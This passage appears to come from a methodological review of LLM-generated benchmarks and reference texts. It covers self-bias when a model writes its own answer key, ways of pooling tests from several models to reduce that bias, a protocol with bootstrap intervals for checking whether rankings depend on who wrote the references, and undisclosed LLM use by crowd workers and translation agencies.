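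*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares 13 models on natural and synthetic cases of conflicting documents. It finds no significant difference between the two kinds of case on its two main measures, but the models' answers were less faithful to the documents in the synthetic cases (0.684 against 0.827). There were only 27 natural cases, so the main results are weak evidence that the two kinds are equivalent.

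### Making generated tests more varied and harder

Better generation methods can correct some of these faults. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, which writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of what to test. It assigns each question random attributes, such as a topic, and picks the most unusual of five drafts. It also checks each step for errors and uses the hardest questions so far as examples for new ones.

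With GPT-4o mini as the writer, they compared BenchMaker and a plain prompt with two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Vocabulary is the entropy of word frequencies across the whole test, and meaning is the average distance between the questions' embeddings. The last two rows give the correlation between 12 models' scores on the generated and the human test:

| Measure | Human | Plain prompt | BenchMaker |
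|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, MATH | 8.05 | 7.09 | 8.98 |
| Vocabulary, MMLU-Pro | 10.40 | 9.61 | 10.17 |
| Meaning, MATH | 0.665 | 0.618 | 0.681 |
| Meaning, MMLU-Pro | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.728 |
| Error rate on the hardest questions, MATH | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.768 |
| Error rate on the hardest questions, MMLU-Pro | 0.751 | 0.587 | 0.759 |
| Correlation, MATH | | 0.687 | 0.935 |
| Correlation, MMLU-Pro | | 0.850 | 0.967 |

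The plain prompt produced tests that were more uniform and easier than the human ones, and BenchMaker largely corrected both problems. For MATH, Yuan and colleagues added the techniques one at a time. The techniques for variety raised the correlation from 0.687 to 0.778, those for correct answers raised it to 0.838, and those for difficulty raised it to 0.935. So uniformity and low difficulty both seem to matter, though the size of each gain may depend on the order of the techniques.

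Some questions looked hard only because their answers were wrong. When Yuan and colleagues added the checks for errors, the error rate on the hardest MATH questions fell from 0.628 to 0.515. The questions also needed more work because the model was poor at judging their difficulty. For MMLU-Pro, the correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.02. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) likewise found that models struggled to identify the hard questions in a reading and writing exam.

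BenchMaker also scored higher than the human tests for matching the description of what to test, but an LLM judge gave those scores, and such scores can depend on how a test presents its answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had LLM judges rate tests for customer-service agents. A carefully made human test scored about as low as tests written by two small Llama models. One likely reason is that the human test usually states only the correct outcome, while the generated tests describe the steps the agent should take.

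### When the model also writes the answer key

In a manual check of 80 BenchMaker questions, six had a wrong answer or no correct option. Yuan and colleagues argue that such errors need not affect a ranking. Suppose that a share K of the questions are faulty and that models A and B both score p on them. If their observed scores are a and b, their accuracies on the sound questions are (a − Kp)/(1 − K) and (b − Kp)/(1 − K), and the difference is:

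(a − b)/(1 − K)

The difference has the same sign as a − b, so the models are ranked correctly apart from random error. But this holds only if both models do equally well on the faulty questions. A model that wrote the answer key may repeat its mistakes when it takes the test, and its wrong answers then match the key and count as correct. With 7.5% faulty questions, this could increase its lead over a rival by as much as 7.5 points.

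The same group later found that this was the main source of self-bias. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests with BenchMaker. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, and defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human test. The average was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. They then changed one part of the test at a time:

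| What comes from the model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: it rewords human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Content: it chooses what to ask | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answers: it writes the key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Answers account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while wording accounts for 15% and 9%. O3-mini, rather than people, reworded the questions and supplied the answers for the content row, so the model's tendencies may have affected that figure.

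Someone who lets a model write questions with definite answers should therefore check the answer key before worrying about style. This advice doesn't apply to the translation experiment, which had no answer key, so the bias must have come from the texts or the judging.

### Reducing the advantage

Rewording the questions has had limited success. In *Silencer*, having another model reword each mathematics question lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.107. Xu and colleagues also suggest rewording by a different model, but warn that it could introduce the rewriter's own biases. Research on judges also suggests caution. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges favor their own answers less, but the preference returned when they removed the differences in style more completely.

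Pooling tests by several models works better. The full Silencer method has the models share ideas for topics, reword each other's questions and correct their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. It then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the pooled results. For mathematics, the figures were:

| Test | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
|---|---|---|
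| BenchMaker, one writer | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the changes to topics, wording and answers | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Pooled with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Pooled with Silencer's weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Averaged over three tasks and two ways of generating tests, the full method reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from simple pooling. The weights favor agreement among the models, so a mistake that most of them share would remain. BenchMaker's correlation is lower here than in the original study, where the tests had 500 questions per subject instead of 50.

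The policy test in *PolicyLLM* (2026) also pools questions written by three models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen-3. A ranking of seven models based only on GPT-4o's questions had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the pooled ranking, mainly because Claude 4 Sonnet fell from second place to last. GPT-4o scored seven points higher on its own questions than on the pool, and Qwen-3 three points higher, while Claude scored 15 points lower.

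Claude scored 69% on its own questions and averaged the same on its rivals' questions, with 49% on GPT-4o's and 89% on Qwen-3's. These figures don't really support the paper's description of Claude as strict toward itself. By the same comparison, GPT-4o scored four points higher on its own questions and Qwen-3 scored five points higher. The figures need caution, though, because Llama 4 scored 82% on the pool but at least 84% on each writer's questions, which would be impossible if the pool simply combined the three sets.

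Another option is to give the model less freedom. For *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand video of people's movements, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates. The correct and incorrect answers come from existing annotations of the videos. Gemini and three other models also try every question without the video, and *SOMA* drops any question that Gemini and at least one other model answer correctly. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) instead includes 10,389 human-written questions alongside DeepSeek's, to see whether its results hold for both.

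The simplest precaution is to leave the model that wrote the test out of the comparison. When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and judged a Bemba test for three weaker open models, all of them ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Xu and colleagues consider such tests reliable when the model writing the test is much better than the models it tests. However, the three open models were also far apart in quality, which makes it easier to agree on their order. GPT-4.1 gave Qwen3 an average rank of 2.56, compared with 2.34 from Gemini and 2.29 from Claude. A difference of that size could change the order of two models that are closer in quality.

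## How to test whether a ranking depends on who wrote the references

A ranking can change even when one person's references replace another's. To judge the effect of switching to model-written references, an evaluator first needs to know how much the ranking changes between sets of human references.

### How far rankings move between human references

Casola and colleagues measured this for summarization in *References Matter*. For every article, they drew one of the human references at random, and they ranked all the systems against the resulting set. They repeated this 100 times and computed tau between every two of the 100 rankings. On SummEval they ranked 20 systems, which form 190 pairs. The last column converts the mean tau into reversed pairs:

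| Metric | Mean tau | Lowest tau | Reversed pairs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | −0.27 | 59 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | −0.06 | 47 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 23 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 20 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.67 | 13 |

With BLEU, a different draw of human references reversed almost a third of the pairs. If a model-written set and a human set agreed at a tau of 0.4 under BLEU, switching to the model's references would disrupt the ranking no more than switching to another person's. Under BLEURT, the same 0.4 would be a clear warning that the ranking depends on who wrote the references.

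These baselines don't carry over to other datasets. On GUMSum, BERTScore's mean tau fell to 0.17, while BLEURT's was again 0.86. But GUMSum had only four systems, and BERTScore's individual values ranged from −1 to 1. On DUC2004, also with four systems, every metric averaged above 0.7. Casola and colleagues suspect this is because the summaries are very short. DUC2004 also has ten times as many documents, so more of the differences between writers cancel out.

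Rankings generally became steadier with more references per article. On SummEval, ROUGE with the maximum rule needed five to ten references to become as steady as BERTScore was with one. Part of this gain comes from overlap between the samples. Each article has eleven references, so two random draws of ten share at least nine, and the resulting rankings can differ only slightly.

A metric can produce steady rankings and still be wrong. BLEURT's rankings were the steadiest, but with a single reference its scores usually correlated less well than ROUGE's with human ratings of individual summaries.

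### A protocol for the comparison

The same idea extends to model-written references:

1. Take a random sample of test items. Collect references for each item from several people and from several models of different families.
2. Give the people and the models the same instructions and length limit, and check that the lengths really match.
3. Measure the average distance between two human references, between two model-written ones, and between a human and a model-written one.
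4. Divide the references into sets that share no texts, and rank the systems under each set. Compute tau between human sets, and between human and model-written sets. Repeat with new random divisions and average the results.
5. Repeat the comparison without the systems that belong to the same families as the models that wrote the references.
6. Have people judge the systems whose order depends on the references.

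Matching the length matters because longer references can favor wordier systems, and an evaluator might then attribute that advantage to the model's phrasing. The third distance in step 3 can reveal a model that varies as much as people do but usually makes different choices.

Each set should also have the same number of writers. In the SummEval experiment, the writer changes from one article to the next, so personal habits partly cancel out, whereas a set by a single model has the same habits throughout. An evaluator who plans to use one model should therefore compare its references with sets that are each written by one person.

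The test needs several people because any one of them may be unusual. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search evaluation, compares rankings of 15 search systems based on different annotators' relevance judgments. On one measure, rankings based on LLM judgments agreed with the reference ranking at a tau of 0.79 to 0.87. One human annotator's judgments moved the third-placed system to ninth. If that person were the only human comparison, almost any model would look like a safe replacement.

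Each metric needs its own test. Wrong names in the references disrupted chrF's ranking more than the learned metrics' rankings. But when Kim and colleagues used references in the wrong language, the learned metrics' rankings shifted while chrF's barely changed.

### A worked case

Suppose that eight systems, A to H, get these rankings, from best to worst:

| References | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First human set | A B C D E F G H |
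| Second human set | B A C E D F H G |
| Model-written set | E B A G C D H F |

Eight systems form 28 pairs. The rankings from the two human sets differ on three pairs, so tau is (25 − 3)/28, or 0.79. The ranking from the model-written set differs from the first human set's ranking on nine pairs, which gives (19 − 9)/28, or 0.36, and from the second's on eight, which gives 0.43.

Suppose that E and G belong to the same families as the models that wrote the references. Seven of the nine reversals involve E or G, because E rises from fifth place to first and G from seventh to fourth. Without them, 15 pairs remain. The model-written set and the first human set disagree on two of these (tau of 0.73), and the human sets disagree on one (0.87). Most of the original disagreement therefore comes from the two systems related to the models that wrote the references.

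This doesn't yet prove self-bias, since E may deserve first place. Human raters can settle the question by comparing the outputs in each of the nine reversed pairs without seeing any reference. They can skip the other 19 pairs, because the two rankings agree on those. If the raters agree with the first human set on seven of the nine, that set orders five more pairs correctly than the model-written set does.

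### An interval around the difference

The two taus of 0.79 and 0.36 differ by 0.43, but each reversed pair changes tau by 0.07, and systems of similar quality can easily swap places by chance. A bootstrap shows how much of the difference could be due to chance. The evaluator draws test items at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then ranks the systems on this sample under every reference set, recomputes both taus and subtracts one from the other. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) uses 2,000 bootstrap samples for the 95% intervals around its taus between rankings of search systems.

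The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Other systems might give a different result, and so might other writers, especially if only two people wrote all the human references.

If the whole interval is above zero, for example from 0.15 to 0.65, the ranking depends on whether people or models wrote the references. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove the opposite, because it may just be wide. To show that the references are interchangeable, the evaluator has to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, and the whole interval must lie below that limit. With eight systems, a limit of 0.10 allows little more than one extra reversal.

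Sometimes different sets of human references already produce very different rankings, as they did under BLEU on SummEval. The metric then can't rank these systems reliably, whoever writes the references, and a better metric or more references per item will help more than changing the writer.

The model-written set may also agree with each human set more closely than the human sets agree with each other. This could happen if models write a kind of average text, as Thennal D K and Hatzel concluded for stories. The ranking would then be steady, but a good system with unusual phrasing could still score too low.

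### A comparison with real systems

Kanojia and colleagues ran part of this test at WMT's 2026 translation competition. They used reference-free metrics to choose one of their seven models' translations of each document as the reference, then ranked the competing systems with chrF. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, the ranking of 30 systems agreed with human ratings at a tau of 0.83 with the model-written references and 0.82 with the human ones. The model-written references therefore worked about as well for ranking, even though raters had scored the human translations 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale.

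Kanojia and colleagues compared each ranking with the raters' ranking but don't report how well the two agreed with each other. Thirty systems form 435 pairs, and the two rankings ordered about 37 and 39 of them differently from the raters. If these were mostly the same pairs, the two rankings are nearly identical. If no pair was in both sets, the rankings disagree on about 76 pairs, and tau between them is about 0.65.

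GPT-5.5 may be a case of self-bias. It wrote 23% of the references and got the highest chrF score against them, but human raters placed it eighth. Kanojia and colleagues don't report its chrF rank against the human reference, so chrF may have favored it there too.

Such a case would barely change the overall tau. Their full comparison of 38 systems had a tau of 0.63 with human ratings, and moving one system from eighth place to first would reverse seven of 703 pairs and change tau by 0.02. An evaluator should therefore check the positions of the writers' own systems separately.

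### Anchors, several writers and disclosure

If human references for the whole test are too expensive, an evaluator can use them for a random subset, called an anchor. For example, system A might lead system B by 6 points on the full test with model-written references. On the anchor, A leads by 5 points with the model's references and by 1 point with the human ones, so the model's references add 4 points to A's lead. Subtracting this bias from the lead on the full test leaves 2 points. The correction is uncertain, particularly with a small anchor, and the evaluator can estimate that uncertainty with the bootstrap.

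The anchor should include the kinds of text where a model is most likely to fail. Kanojia and colleagues had human references for only six of their 16 language pairs, and none for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. An early version of their selection method chose 154 documents that a language identifier placed in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian, and 131 of them should have been in one of those three languages. They fixed the problem by penalizing output in the wrong language, but the result of 0.83 against 0.82 doesn't cover the three languages because they had no human references.

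An anchor also lets the evaluator repeat the test on new systems. Good agreement on older systems is weak evidence about a new one that writes like the model that wrote the references.

Having models from several families write the references limits the advantage of any one family. No model wrote more than a quarter of Kanojia's references, and the published records show which model wrote each one. An evaluator with such records can compare two systems using only references from other families, much as Vamvas and colleagues always took the reference from a third system. Selecting the most varied texts helps less, as the experiment with model-written source texts showed.

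Disclosing how references were produced matters more as they become less purely human. For its translation competition, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference. In the data for the accompanying metrics competition, WMT (2026) labels every reference "human", "postedit" or "pseudo". Users can tell from the "postedit" label which references may have the kind of bias that Dhaipule and colleagues found with corrected translations. Kanojia and colleagues go further for model-written references, recording the model, the prompt, the rejected candidates with their scores, and any later edits.

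### Human references that models helped to write

Labeling a reference as human-written or model-written is reliable only to the extent that the evaluator knows how the writers worked. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts, a job very similar to writing references. They used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers used an LLM.

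Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found similar LLM use among crowd workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that models had written about a third of 168 summaries. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, they asked some workers not to use LLMs and made copying harder, either by disabling it or by showing the abstract as an image. Doing both lowered the estimated share from 28% to 16%.

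The summaries that their classifier flagged were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the others. They retained more of the essential keywords (40.1% against 31.2%), so an evaluator who checks only for quality might prefer the model-written ones.

More recent figures depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran an opinion survey with open-ended questions in the summer of 2025. They estimated from copying, pasting and other behavior that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific used LLMs, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and people may use models less for giving opinions than for writing summaries.

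In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 people who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written responses, and six of the 44 kept them in their data without special treatment. More studies were probably affected, since the most experienced researchers had noticed such responses more often than those with a year or two of experience.

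Comparing human and model-written references understates the bias if models wrote some of the "human" references. If a share p of these references comes from models like those under test, the measured bias is on average 1 − p times the true bias. For example, if a third of the references are affected, a true bias of 6 points will be measured as about 4.

References taken from published text may have the same problem. Datasets of research papers often use the abstract as the reference summary, and *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that almost 90% of papers in PMC, a large biomedical archive, showed such signs by the end of 2025. But estimates vary widely, and *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives 12% for journal articles in all fields in 2024. The years and methods differ, and signs of assistance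 can mean anything from light editing to whole paragraphs written by a model.

Widespread help from language models doesn't necessarily make published writing uniform. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but its vocabulary became more varied. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, then returned to their historical level in 2026.

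An evaluator should collect all the human reference sets for a comparison at about the same time, because human references from different years may differ for reasons unrelated to models. The shift toward longer words, for example, began before authors could have used LLMs, although Kosch and colleagues conclude that the models sped it up. They couldn't tell which papers had model help, so their results don't show how assistance changes an individual text.

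### Checking commissioned references

Forbidding machine help doesn't reliably keep it out of references, even when professionals write them. For its 2020 competition, WMT told translation agencies not to edit machine output and warned that it would reject such work. The agency that produced the Czech reference edited machine output anyway, and the organizers didn't notice. Kloudová and colleagues became suspicious because of BLEU differences in two comparisons.

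They first compared the suspicious reference with the output of two systems. An online system scored 41.1 BLEU against it and the best system in the competition scored 35.9, although human raters had scored the best system much higher (82.8 versus 70.5). The reference was closer to the online system's output in 104 of 130 documents. They then compared the reference with two new human translations, which it matched much less closely (28.9 and 24.2 BLEU). The agency admitted the editing after the investigation.

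Similarity alone was not proof, because the online system's output was closer to one of the new human translations (31.1) than to the suspicious reference, and Kloudová and colleagues believe that this translator worked from scratch. Reading the sentences gave more convincing evidence, since the reference repeated the machine's mistakes, including a misspelled company name.

An evaluator can adapt these checks by giving the source texts to several popular models. A reference that is much closer to one model's output than to other people's references deserves a careful reading. The check probably works best for translation, where the source limits the choice of words. It can miss model output that the writer reworded or obtained with an unusual prompt.

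Lists of typical AI words are a poor alternative. In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, the use of such words peaked around 2024 and then declined. Automatic detectors are also unreliable, particularly on short texts.

Records of how someone wrote a text are more useful. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can show when a long passage appears all at once. In the first Prolific experiment, the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text but only 9% of the others. Disabling copy and paste removes this evidence, and on Mechanical Turk it also lowered response quality. A writer can still get around keystroke recording by retyping a model's text from another screen.

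Human references written before late 2022 avoid the problem of writers using chatbots, but the writers may still have used older translation systems. Current models may also have seen these references in training.
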